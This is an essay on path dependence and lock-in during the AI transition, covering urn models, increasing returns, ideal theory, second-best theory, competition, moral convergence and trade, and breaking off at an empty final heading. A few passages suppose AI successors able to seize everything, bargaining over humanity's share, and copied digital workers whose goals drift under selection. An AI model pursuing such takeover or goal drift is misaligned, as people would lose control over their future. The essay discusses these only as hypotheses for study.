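# Does the path through the AI transition decide which futures remain reachable?

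## What it means for a path to fix an outcome

A process is path dependent when its final result depends on the order and content of earlier events. The idea comes from economics and political science. Many people who think about AI have described a good world they hope to see after advanced AI. Such a world is an end state, meaning a lasting condition of the world defined by its main features. The transition is the period between today and an end state, and it closes when AI does most intellectual work and the main political arrangements have settled. If events during the transition decide which end states people can still reach, then describing the best one leaves much of the problem unsolved.

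Suppose people expect to vote, once AI has made everybody rich, for a world where many societies live side by side, each in its own way. That vote could come too late. In an example from the philosopher William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), space settlement becomes possible soon after advanced AI, star systems go to whoever gets there first, and holding one takes far fewer resources than taking one. The groups that happen to be most powerful in those few years then own nearly everything from then on. The election can still take place, but the voters don't control much of what they are voting about.

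The worried friend assumes that AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. The friend also expects an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that comes from AI doing AI research, and so talks of years rather than centuries. As of December 2026, AI has not got that far, though it already writes a good deal of software and helps with AI research.

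Aligned AI reliably does what its legitimate controllers intend, or acts on the values its makers meant it to have. Alignment alone would not end the friends' argument. MacAskill considers a world where aligned superintelligence arrives and either the United States or China becomes the dominant power. The AI works as intended in both cases, but the long-run future may still differ a great deal depending on which country dominates.

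### Two urns

The standard model of path dependence is the Pólya urn. A very large urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball without looking, returns it, and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this until the urn is full.

The first draw is a coin flip. If it comes up red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and the chance of red on the next draw rises to two in three. A few red draws at the start go a long way:

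| Draws so far | Balls in the urn | Chance the next ball is red | Chance red ends up above half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 red, 1 black | 50% | 50% |
| One red | 2 red, 1 black | 67% | 75% |
| Two red | 3 red, 1 black | 75% | 87.5% |
| Three red | 4 red, 1 black | 80% | 94% |

Before the first draw, the final share of red could be anything. After 100 draws the urn may hold any number of red balls from 1 to 101, each equally likely, so an even split is no more likely than a very lopsided one. But in any single run, red's share settles down. The first draw moves it by 17 percentage points. By the time the urn holds 1,002 balls, 700 of them red, another draw moves the share by less than a tenth of a point, and there is roughly a 95% chance that red will finish between 67% and 73%. Draws also have more effect when they come early. Three red draws at the start raise red's chance of a final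 majority from 50% to 94%, but the same three draws in an urn that already holds fifty of each colour raise it only to about 62%.

Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, describes a "Balancing Process" that differs from the Pólya urn in one rule. Each drawn ball goes back with a ball of the opposite colour. Three reds in a row at the start are much rarer (1 chance in 24, against 1 in 4 in the Pólya urn), and they leave one red ball and four black ones. The next draw is then probably black, which adds a red. The urn moves back towards half red and half black whatever the first draws are.

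In the balancing urn, each draw depends on earlier ones, but the mix the urn ends up with does not. Page thinks people confuse these two kinds of dependence all the time, and illustrates the difference with the American West. Whether gold rushers or farmers went first decided which regions filled up in 1852, but people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California even without the gold strike. The friend who trusts the vote can likewise accept that the AI transition will be full of accidents and still believe that they won't change the long-run outcome.

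Real societies contain both sorts of feedback, but forecasts can easily include only one. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in recent scenarios where humans gradually lose control to AI, every feedback loop reinforces the loss and nobody organises to stop it. Jedlička counts path dependence and lock-in among the social mechanisms that could make the course of AI branch, or even reverse.

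Page also cautions that the Pólya urn is, strictly, only half of path dependence, because the tally of past draws matters but their order does not. Drawing red, red, black leaves the same urn as drawing black, red, red. In politics, the order of events usually matters. A law that limits what a government may do with AI has a different effect if it passes before that government controls an automated army than if it passes after.

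The other caution comes from the ergodic theorem, which Page thinks historians neglect. If a process has a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, and it can get from any state to any other, however improbable the route, then it has a single long-run pattern that early events cannot change. Anyone who worries that early events will fix the outcome therefore has to explain which condition fails. Perhaps the rules themselves change along the way, or some state has no route back. Even if all the conditions hold, the route back may take too long to help anyone.

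### Increasing returns

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, by the economist Brian Arthur (1983), gives a reason why people, unlike balls in an urn, would follow an early lead. Under increasing returns, an option becomes more rewarding as more people take it. If cars arrived all at once on an island with no rule about which side of the road to use, everyone would do better driving where most others drove. One side would become standard, and an event as small as a dog running into the road on the first morning might decide which.

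Arthur's formal model has two technologies, A and B, and two types of buyer who arrive in random order. Suppose one type gets 10 from B and 5 from A, the other type has the opposite tastes, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. A buyer who prefers B will still choose A if 5 plus the number of A-users exceeds 10 plus the number of B-users, which happens once A is at least six users ahead. From then on both types choose A, and its lead can only grow. A random sequence of arrivals will sooner or later give one technology such a lead. If each adopter instead made a technology less attractive, say by bidding up the price of its parts, a lead would push newcomers to the other technology and the market would stay split.

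The winning technology may not be the better one, and a small tax or subsidy will not shift the market once the lead is large. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that foresight can make lock-in worse, since buyers who expect a technology to win have one more reason to choose it. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, applies the idea to delegating work to AI. Delegating may be sensible for each person, but without shared norms the habit can spread until everyone's standards of knowledge have dropped. Hila also argues that users will change what they do if they come to find a model unreliable, and that even a stable pattern can give way when conditions shift far enough.

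Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that politics is even more prone to path dependence than markets are. He took four causes from Arthur, all of which are present in new institutions: high start-up costs, skills that people build up by using something, gains from doing what others do, and the wish to back the likely winner. He added a fifth, which has no real counterpart in technology. A group that holds political authority can use it to rewrite the rules in its own favour, turning a small advantage in power into a large one.

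The economists Liebowitz and Margolis argued that bad lock-in is rare wherever someone could have foreseen it, because investors who spot the better long-run option will pay for it through its early losses. Pierson replied that this doesn't hold in politics, where nobody can patent a constitution, politicians mostly look to the next election, and poor institutions seldom go bankrupt. He added that people who design institutions often deliberately make them hard to change, to constrain their rivals. I find it hard to see how the market argument applies to politics, at least for basic institutions.

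He conceded that governments can sometimes order everybody to switch at once, as Britain did with metric units. The persistence he documents lasts for decades or, in some cases, a century or more. Of 40 very large American voluntary associations founded before 1900, 19 kept more than about 1% of the population as members for at least fifty years. Around the time he wrote, 10 were still above that mark and 30 had dropped below it. Anyone who claims that the AI transition will settle things permanently therefore needs to point to something stronger than ordinary political inertia.

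### Lock-in

The stronger idea is lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes have a non-negligible probability than before. This follows Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023). *AGI and Lock-in* counts a feature of the long-run future as locked in from a given time if there is notable uncertainty about it before that time and much less afterwards. Human extinction would be a lock-in. So would many independent groups setting off into space in different directions, if this made coordination among all of them permanently impossible. Each group could keep changing, but the large class of futures that require all of them to coordinate would no longer be reachable.

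Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject the more natural definition, that something is locked in when nobody can change it, because it depends on whose options one counts. MacAskill has the same worry, since a ruling group might be able to change its mind but never do so, and that is one of the main cases the word ought to cover. The probabilistic definition covers this case but, as its inventors admit, does not distinguish a rash decision by one ruler from the settled view of a society that has thought for a very long time and remains open to argument.

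MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" and sets three conditions for it. The effect must be one that could easily not have happened if history had gone differently. It must last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation. And it must change, in a predictable direction, how good we should expect the future to be. The last condition matters because an event could change the world for a billion years without giving anyone a reason to prefer or prevent it.

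There is no sharp line between lock-in and milder path dependence. MacAskill guesses that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. The first draw from the Pólya urn also reduces the variance of red's final share by a third, from 1/12 to 1/18, which is a large effect but still leaves much of the outcome undecided.

A contest that nobody controls can also produce lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky sorts long-run futures into three groups: governments fix whatever they like about their societies, military competition fills the galaxy with the most aggressive and hard-working beings, or the world stays open, perhaps because people took steps to keep it so. If what people decide this century determines which of the three comes about, those decisions matter enormously, even if the world stays open.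 Karnofsky acknowledges that this part of the larger argument is under-developed. The meaning of lock-in is separate from the technologies that could make it last, such as AI that enforces a constitution indefinitely.

### Reachable, possible, likely

An end state is reachable if it still has a non-negligible probability, given where the world now stands and who holds power in it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest thinking of this as the probability that an observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating things like the weather as random.

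A future must be more than physically possible to count as reachable. In the urn with 700 red balls and 302 black ones, the next thousand draws could all be black, but the chance that black ends in the majority is below one in a billion billion billion. Similarly, if a small group that detests pluralism commands every army, a plural world would still be physically possible, since the rulers could change their minds, but it might be too unlikely to count as reachable.

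It is a looser test than being likely. At the start, red has one chance in ten of ending with more than 90% of the balls, which is unlikely but clearly reachable. Three black draws at the outset cut that chance to one in ten thousand. If a share above 90% stands for the world the two friends want, this is what the worried one means by an outcome that disappears before the vote: nobody decided against it, and a few early events went another way. (Where "negligible" begins is a judgement, and with the whole future at stake some people would still fight for one in ten thousand.)

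### Four positions

People hold roughly four views on this question. Some want to describe the destination first, since it is hard to steer towards a world that nobody has pictured. Others expect different routes to lead to much the same end, because competition, technology or moral reflection pushes every society in the same direction. The worried friend sides with a third group, who think the transition fixes the outcome because whoever holds power when AGI arrives largely decides which end states remain reachable. MacAskill shares much of that worry, and would aim for an intermediate state he calls viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be.

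## The case for describing the destination first

People who want to start with the destination complain that hardly anyone has described one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, MacAskill said that companies talk about building AGI but not about how humans and trillions of AI systems would live together afterwards. He called the vision "just a void" and admitted that he, a moral philosopher, has no clue what the good society would look like. According to *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes*, a post on LessWrong, the best available plan is still to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold.

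Laine and Hinder (2024) recall in *Positive visions for AI* that the AI safety movement began with larger hopes, among people who wanted to colonise the universe. Then some researchers came to think extinction was so likely that they worked only on preventing it, people in policy stopped talking about anything that sounded like science fiction, and progress in machine learning drew attention to concrete research. None of these changes is a reason to think that a good end state is impossible to describe or not worth describing.

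### Why start at the end

MacAskill describes two ways of preparing for AGI. One is to start from AI that matches people at some crucial tasks and model what changes over the next decade. The other is to picture a future he would feel really good about and ask how the world could miss it. Working backwards can reveal problems that a list of disasters would omit. In his example of the race for star systems, nobody dies and no AI misbehaves, so it might not look like a problem. But anyone who starts by picturing a world of many independent societies will soon ask who will own those systems.

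Wehner (2025), in *Envision paradise in the face of catastrophe*, at first found it hard to engage with positive visions of the future when superintelligence might kill everyone within a decade, but now thinks they are essential for steering towards a good one. Norman (2026) provides the fullest survey of these visions, in *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, and explains why they are needed: "You can't navigate by negation alone". Far too many possible futures avoid catastrophe for that goal alone to set a direction.

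Most reachable futures may be mediocre. Forethought's essay series *Better Futures* argues that a near-best future is a small target, and one of its models treats a future's value as the product of several factors. Suppose there are five factors, such as how free people are and how they treat digital minds, each scored from 0 to 1. A civilisation that scores 1 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth achieves a tenth of what it could have. If the scores were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, the average future would be worth about 3% of the best one, and fewer than one in a thousand would be worth at least half as much as the best.

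These bleak numbers depend on multiplying the marks. Averaging them instead gives the civilisation with one bad mark a score of 82% and puts half of all futures above 50%. Whether a single terrible failing ruins everything else or only counts against it is a moral question. People will disagree about it, and they can hardly debate it without describing some end states.

The next argument is about motivation. Norman thinks that dwelling on catastrophe paralyses some people, and that a clear aim can keep them working. Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, argues that averting apocalypse isn't enough and calls for a pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope. Some forecasters have begun to describe futures they want. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, released "Plan A". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents it as a wish list and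 a positive vision, and explicitly not as another prediction.

The futures described so far may not motivate many people. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI companies describe as success. A world without work appealed to 20% and put off 65%. Most (59%) rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. These results support describing destinations first, because if most people dislike where a project is going, it is useful to find out before it gets there.

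The poll also bears on the most philosophical argument, that what is good and what is feasible are separate questions. Nobody needs an eradication plan to see that a world without malaria is better than one with it. The respondents apparently judged the end states in the same way, without anyone explaining how they would come about. But Teslo suspects that many of them sensed that the paths to these worlds would slowly strip ordinary people of control, in which case they were judging the paths too.

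### Five families of vision

Norman sorts the published visions into five rough clusters, which overlap and can combine. All of them more or less assume cured diseases, clean energy and general prosperity. Speeches by heads of AI companies usually don't go beyond these benefits.

In one family, cooperation comes from abundance. AI makes the economy so much larger that fighting over shares is not worthwhile, and AI representatives make deals easy to find and enforce. The situation is also defence-dominant, meaning that holding something takes far fewer resources than taking it. This family specifies incentives and leaves people to decide what to do with their wealth. It assumes that people value each further gain less as they get richer, and that they care more about what they have than about having more than their neighbours. It also assumes that nobody gains a decisive advantage, a lead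 large enough to impose their will on everyone else, before the systems for making deals exist. Whether abundance would bring cooperation is a further question, and the supply of some goods cannot grow. If two groups claim the same holy site, the standard answer is a lottery, but nobody has worked out how to set one up or enforce the result.

Liberal pluralists start from the claim that no one, however wise, has the right to impose their values on others. Their main safeguard is a right of exit, since people who can leave cannot get trapped in somebody else's utopia. This requires somewhere to go and agreement on ground rules among people who agree on little else. It also requires an enforcer strong enough to protect the right of exit even against a superintelligence, and nobody can exit from the enforcer itself. Norman, who finds this family of views the most compelling, adds that someone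 could design digital minds that never want to leave, however badly their lives are going, so the enforcer would also need a say in which minds people may create.

Waypoint visions leave the final state unspecified. They include viatopia and the long reflection, a proposed safe and stable period in which humanity works out its values before making irreversible choices. Both depend on the assumptions that what people would learn justifies the delay and that reflection makes progress. But making the world safe enough to reflect in may require irreversible decisions about global government or space settlement, which are among the decisions the reflection was meant to consider.

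In a gloomier family of scenarios, humanity bargains with AI successors that could take everything. Humanity accepts a bounded share of the universe, and in return it survives and flourishes there. The share has to be enough for a good life, and the AIs need a reason to agree and then to keep their word over cosmological timescales. Humans might have leverage while they can still refuse to release the AIs, or the AIs might want a reputation for honouring deals with the weak. But humans would have little reason to trust an AI's promises unless they could read its mind, and if they could read it that well, they could probably build an aligned AI instead.

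The remaining family asks AI to work out what people would want on reflection. Its best-known proposal is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which one powerful system estimates what humanity would wish for if people knew more and thought better. The system acts only where those wishes strongly agree, needs less agreement to veto something, and is meant to fail visibly if it finds no agreement. In decentralised versions, each person has an AI agent that extrapolates their wishes and bargains with other people's agents. Either way, the AI must extrapolate people's wishes without distorting them, and nobody has an easy way to check that it has. In the decentralised versions, if everybody shares a moral blind spot, all their agents may share it too.

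### Destinations and processes

A bargain with AI successors is a destination vision, meaning that it specifies an end state. Abundance, pluralism and waypoints are what Norman calls generators, or process visions. They specify rules or conditions that should produce good outcomes, but not which outcomes. Extrapolation, at least in Yudkowsky's version, is closer to a process vision, since he meant it as a first step towards whatever humanity would want next.

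So four of the five families don't really describe what the world should look like after AGI. This is awkward for anyone who thinks the destination has to come first. They can reply that rules are also a goal, and that one can reason backwards from them just as well. For example, someone who wants exit rights can already ask where people would go and who would protect them on the way out. That reply seems fair, but it gives "destination" a much looser meaning than it first appeared to have.

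The difference between destination and process visions matters most for lock-in. Supporters of a destination vision will close off other options to secure the future they want, while supporters of a process vision count closing off options as failure. Process supporters would accept a very strange world so long as its inhabitants could still correct course. Yet they seem to need some lock-in too, because a rule against permanent rules would itself have to be permanent. Norman's partial answer is to make the rule like a constitution, which is hard but not impossible to amend. After AGI, though, a rule that is hard to change may be almost as fixed as a permanent one.

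Process visions also make it harder to separate the good from the feasible. Suppose everyone in a pluralist world ends up following the same way of life. Liberals would have no complaint if everyone had chosen it freely, but they would object if competition had gradually made every alternative unliveable. The two worlds might have the same customs and equally contented people and differ only in their history, so a liberal can't judge such an end state from its description alone.

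Norman also finds that people who seem to want different futures often disagree about something else, such as whether attack will be easier than defence. Someone who mainly fears that small groups will misuse AI to cause mass death will accept more concentrated power, while someone who mainly fears lock-in will want power spread widely, even if that brings some chaos. The two could rank every possible world the same way and still aim for different ones, because they disagree about which would last.

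### Everest and the Mona Lisa

Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether reformers need a picture of the ideal. John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) set the terms of the debate, thought they should start with one. According to *Against Ideal Guidance, Again*, he judged principles of justice by what would follow if everyone accepted and complied with them, and turned to the problems of less cooperative societies afterwards. He thought that without the ideal, reformers have no systematic way to tell which injustices are most serious or what their reforms should work towards. Wiens, in *An Internal Problem for Ideal Theory*, describes the view that the ideal comes first as the prevailing one among political philosophers.

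In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked the view that we must know the ideal before we can compare alternatives. We can find out whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is taller than both. Nor is knowing the ideal enough. In another of Sen's comparisons, which openDemocracy's *Amartya Sen and idea of justice* presents alongside the first, believing that the Mona Lisa is the most perfect picture in the world doesn't settle whether a Picasso is better than a Van Gogh. The political theorist Valentini states the general complaint that knowing what a perfectly just society looks like is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing imperfect ones. By the same reasoning, a government could choose between two AI treaties without knowing what the best possible galaxy would look like.

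Mountains are easy to compare because everyone measures them in metres, but justice has no agreed unit. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) objects that reformers must also weigh principles against each other, and sometimes decide whether to sacrifice one generation for later ones. It concludes that they need a theory of the ideal after all. The AI transition is full of such trade-offs, since people alive now bear risks for benefits that would mostly go to others.

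*Against Ideal Guidance, Again* distinguishes an evaluative standard from an ideal. An evaluative standard lists the things that matter, such as personal liberty and material well-being, and says how much each counts. An ideal is the world that does best by that standard. Weighing liberty against material well-being requires a standard, but someone can have one without knowing which possible world is best, just as surveyors could use metres before anyone had measured Everest. The objection therefore shows that Sen needs a standard as well as a series of comparisons, but not that he needs an ideal.

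A better reason to describe the destination first is that reformers who only compare nearby options can get stuck at a "local maximum", which is better than the options close to it but may be much worse than more distant ones. A reader commenting on Crooked Timber's *The politics of the second-best* (2023) gave this as one reason for thinking recent attacks on ideal theory misguided. In ordinary politics, reformers can usually reverse course and try something else. After a lock-in they can't, so it becomes far more important to know beforehand whether a much better future lies in another direction. A rough description of the possible destinations would be enough for that.

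### The second best

Even a correct picture of the ideal can be a poor guide to the next step. The Blog of the APA post *Affirmative Action and the General Theory of the Second Best* (2023) describes a habit among philosophers of imagining a perfectly just world and then trying to make ours as similar to it as possible. If race would play no part in university admissions there, they conclude that it should play none here. But as the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster explained in "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), when one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, satisfying the others may make things worse.

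Suppose a firm makes a solvent that pollutes a river. Buyers will take Q million litres a year at a price of 12 − Q dollars a litre. Each litre costs $2 to make and does $6 of damage downstream, so society should want more of it only while buyers would pay at least $8, which makes the ideal output 4 million litres a year. The ideal has two features, competition between firms and a pollution tax of $6 a litre. With both in place, firms charge $8 and produce 4 million litres.

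A monopolist produces less than competing firms would, to keep the price up, and stops when the revenue from one more litre, 12 − 2Q, no longer covers its cost. It makes 5 million litres without the tax and 2 million with it. Competing firms that pay no tax drive the price down to $2 and make 10 million. The benefit to society, after subtracting production costs and damage, is 4Q − Q²/2 million dollars:

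| | With the pollution tax | Without the pollution tax |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | $8 million | −$10 million |
| Monopoly | $6 million | $7.5 million |

An untaxed, polluting monopoly lacks both features of the ideal and gives society a benefit of $7.5 million. Breaking up the monopoly turns that benefit into a loss of $10 million, while imposing the tax instead lowers it to $6 million. Either reform alone makes the market more like the ideal but leaves society worse off, because the monopolist's greed had been limiting pollution. Society gains only if both reforms are made together.

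Liberal pluralism may face the same difficulty. In the future it aims for, AI capability is widely spread and there are strong defences against misuse. Norman observes that spreading capability also makes misuse easier, and that distributed power may collapse if the defences are not ready in time. A government that spread capability first, because a good end state would have it, could repeat the mistake of breaking up the monopoly without taxing the pollution.

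Wiens (2016) replies in *Assessing ideal theories* that the theorem does not in general defeat the view that reformers should try to establish the defining features of an ideally just society. In the solvent market, a government able to make both reforms should make both. But the theorem does mean that reformers need an analysis of causes and alternatives, which ideal theorists have usually left to other people. Filling in the table above, for example, takes some knowledge of how monopolists set their output, which a theory of justice alone does not provide.

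When part of the ideal is out of reach, the best remaining option may look nothing like it. Wiens (2019) says that this option need not be the closest feasible approximation to the ideal, and in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the point from policies to the abstract principles behind them. A 2022 reply, *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, argues that the best achievable world is plausibly also the closest one to the ideal if people describe worlds by the things that are valuable in themselves, and more of each such thing is always better.

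The solvent market illustrates the reply. Competition and taxes are only means, and measured by benefit to society, the untaxed monopoly, at $7.5 million, is closer to the ideal's $8 million than either half-reformed market is. The comparison is harder when several things are valuable, because to say which world is "closest" one has to know how much liberty would make up for a given loss of health, and that again requires an evaluative standard.

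Despite these objections, there is still a case for saying what would make an end state good, and how much each part matters, before knowing how to get there. There is also a case for sketching worlds very unlike ours, since this may reveal that some are much better than any world close to ours. Neither justifies copying features of the picture one at a time, or settling on a target without asking which targets are reachable. Liberal pluralists, for instance, would have to decide whether they value exit for its own sake or because it prevents domination. If they value it as a means, a right to leave that nobody can yet enforce might do harm, because people may give up other protections in exchange for it.

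## The case that different routes lead to the same end

Different routes through the AI transition will lead to the same end only if some force keeps pulling the world back towards it. The usual candidates are competition, moral reflection and superintelligence. Only the last two are very reassuring, since competition could lead every society to an outcome that none of them wanted.

### Competition

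Something like this has probably happened before. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of farming, which produces more food per acre than foraging. Farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought foragers over land, so over thousands of years the foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and most people would probably have rejected the change, but nobody was in a position to choose. Farming also began separately in several parts of the world, so the outcome hardly depended on who started first.

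Assadi calls a repeat of this an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Suppose firms can copy and modify digital workers. They will make more copies of the ones that work hardest, and after many rounds the workers' goals may be quite different from those of the people who designed the first ones. In an extreme case, which Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the workers are no longer conscious, because consciousness doesn't help them compete.

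Countries today keep many harmful policies without being outcompeted, which seems to be evidence against this convergence. Many restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, for example, although nuclear power is generally safer. But Assadi thinks the present may be unusual. People live far above subsistence, so their societies can survive mistakes, and technology changes too fast for any one set of institutions to win out everywhere. If growth and invention ever level off, competition will have time to weed out less effective institutions.

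Three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage large enough that each society can ignore its rivals. Suppose someone gives each of these a 60% chance, assuming that the ones before it have failed. All three then fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If nothing else can hold competition back, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least that high. Assadi argues only that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence, and doesn't defend any particular number.

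In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson makes a related argument against MacAskill, who warns in *What We Owe the Future* that someone might use AGI to freeze their values forever. Hanson objects that MacAskill confuses two processes: an immortal power taking over the world, and competition gradually making the fittest values the most common. He doubts the first, because immortality doesn't keep values stable. Software "consistently rots" even though it never dies, and cities and firms can outlive everyone in them while their values still change.

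Hanson's view still allows the route to matter, because people decide along the way whether to build the institutions MacAskill wants, which would be strong enough to limit competition while humanity reflects. Hanson guesses that such institutions would make values converge much faster than competition would.

Competition also leaves much about a society undecided. It turned nearly everyone into farmers, but the farmers worshipped different gods and lived under different kinds of government. Assadi grants that some constitutions and many features of the world religions have lasted without any obvious competitive advantage. Fitness also often depends on what everyone else is doing. On Arthur's island of new drivers, drivers are unfit if they keep to the side of the road that most others don't use, and that could be either side.

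### When steering could replace selection

Competition may also not last long enough to bring different routes to the same end. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas (2024), in *On the emergence of history's reins*, describe history as a series of blind forces, in which physics gave rise to biological evolution, and evolution to culture, without any foresight. Humans can look ahead, but they do it well only on small and medium scales. They can run a mass vaccination campaign, but hardly anyone works towards a chosen state of international politics fifty years from now.

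Deliberate steering on the largest scale would be a new kind of force, because it could anticipate its possible successors and decide which of them to allow. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call its rise to dominance the Choice Transition. It requires a sufficiently powerful agent, or coalition of agents, that

- sees far enough ahead to understand and shape new forces as they emerge,
- cares significantly about long-term consequences, and
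- can coordinate well enough to do what it thinks would be good.

The world currently falls far short on all three. AI could help with foresight and coordination. For example, two governments that won't reveal their secrets to each other could let an AI negotiator see both sides' files, propose a fair bargain and then be deleted. AI inspectors could check a weapons site without leaking anything else they saw there. But AI could also make things worse. Many owners now use some slack in their firms to do things that don't maximise profit. Competition from AI systems that pursue narrow goals extremely well might remove that slack, leaving everyone less able to influence the outcome.

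Cotton-Barratt and Douglas guess that a Choice Transition is very likely at some point, for some agent, and that it would probably never be reversed. The agent could be a liberal democracy with a sufficiently well-informed electorate rather than a single ruler. They base this guess on argument rather than data. If they are right, the case for convergence by competition depends on timing. Farming took thousands of years to spread. If steering becomes possible within decades of AGI, competition will have had little time to make societies alike, and what happens next will depend on who is steering.

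### A large island or a small one

Different routes could lead to different worlds and still not matter, if most of those worlds were about equally good. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in Forethought's series on better futures, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity to a ship looking for an uninhabited island. The ship will probably arrive if the island is large and close. If the island is small, the ship needs good navigation, or small boats that can reach it even if the rest of the crew doesn't.

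"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" that might be both very good and easy to reach. In it, a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, bargaining has replaced war, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Someone who mainly wants people to live as they please might think this is close to the best possible future, and that abundance and freedom will lead to it by default.

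Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that such a world could have a terrible flaw that its inhabitants never notice. People might own digital minds as they own software today, which could be a grave wrong even if the minds enjoy their work. Or people might give digital minds the vote, and because these minds can multiply faster, they would soon outvote everyone else. If something about human values is distinctively important, the future could then lose almost everything worthwhile. The inhabitants could also be wrong about how many people there should be. On the "total view", a population is as good as the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a "critical-level view", a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold, and subtracts value if its wellbeing falls below it. A future full of happy but very short-lived digital minds could be very good on the first view and worse than nothing on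 the second.

The size of the island depends on how we compare the value of different futures, and the essay compares them using gambles. Common-sense utopia is worth less than half as much as a near-best future if a coin flip between the near-best future and extinction would be better than having common-sense utopia for certain. Many people would say the coin flip is worse, because it risks a hundred billion happy lives, and on their view the island is large. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their own view isn't intuitively obvious. It implies that one should hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction over many futures that seem wonderful, though they add that hoping for a gamble is different from being entitled to take it.

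They still conclude that the island is probably small, partly because it is surprisingly hard to write down a plausible moral view that is easy to satisfy. They also note that environmentalists, socialists, religious conservatives and people who worry about global poverty can all see today's world as a moral catastrophe, each for a different reason. At most some of these views are right, but few of them are easy to satisfy.

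### Reflection

Even if very few possible futures are good, people may reach one if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to build them. Perhaps future people will try equally hard to find out what is good.

There is a decent case that different societies would eventually reach the same moral views, whichever route they took through the AI transition. Much moral disagreement comes from factual mistakes, self-interest or never having thought about the matter, and people with plenty of money, time and AI advisers should be less prone to all three. If there are moral facts, careful inquirers might converge on them much as mathematicians in different countries prove the same theorems. It would then hardly matter which society was dominant after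 the transition, provided its people kept thinking about moral questions.

*Convergence and Compromise* requires convergence to be widespread among people with power, accurate, and motivating. Each condition could fail separately. If there are moral facts, the truth may be so alien that people who learn it aren't motivated by it. If there aren't any, "accurate" has to mean something like what a person would want after ideal reflection, and people who start with different values have no obvious reason to end up wanting the same things.

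Today's agreement may also be misleading. Some philosophers think that a life goes well if it feels good, others that it needs things like knowledge and friendship, and others that it goes well when people get what they want. At present, they can all support the same charities, because money, education and health help on every view. But a civilisation that can design new kinds of minds would have to choose between these views. It could fill other star systems with machines in permanent bliss, which would be a triumph on the first view and an almost total waste on the second. So people could increasingly agree on how to improve the world of 2026 and still be heading for a bitter argument about which minds to create.

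Aeroplanes also differ from moral ideals in that engineers find out about a bad design when the plane crashes, whereas a civilisation that is wrong about digital minds might never get such a signal. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far.

### Trade

If people don't agree, perhaps they can still bargain. Suppose one group wants blissful machines, another wants lives full of friendship and effort, each thinks the other's ideal nearly worthless, and each owns half the stars. If they keep to themselves, each gets 50% of what it could have had. If someone designs a life that both groups rate at 80% of their ideal, they can fill every star system with such lives and each get 80%. But if the best compromise rates only 40%, they do better apart, and each group still loses half the possible value by its own standards.

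Trade works better when people want different things. If most people care only about Earth and the nearest stars, a minority that cares how the rest of the universe is used could buy distant galaxies very cheaply. Moorhouse and MacAskill find partial agreement combined with trade more plausible than full convergence.

Extortion is the main danger. A group could threaten to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless someone meets its demands. Unlike ordinary trade, which benefits both sides, a threat leaves its victim worse off than if the two had never met. The people who care most about suffering are the most vulnerable to this threat, and they can't safely rely on always refusing, because the group may then carry it out.

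Carrying out even a small number of threats would do great damage. MacAskill roughly estimates that suffering deserves four to ten times as much weight as happiness. Suppose a civilisation devotes 95% of its resources to something ideal and 5% to carrying out threats. With a weight of four, the result is worth 95 − 20, or 75% of the best; with a weight of ten, it is worth 45%. The net value falls to zero if threats take up 20% of resources at a weight of four, or about 9% at a weight of ten. Trade can therefore make up for moral disagreement only if someone has already set up rules against extortion and has the power to enforce them, so even here the outcome depends on what people do before trading starts.

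After working through these arguments, one of the two authors expected a surviving civilisation to achieve about 5–10% of what it could. That is a personal judgement, but it is far from an expectation of convergence.

### Leaving it to superintelligence

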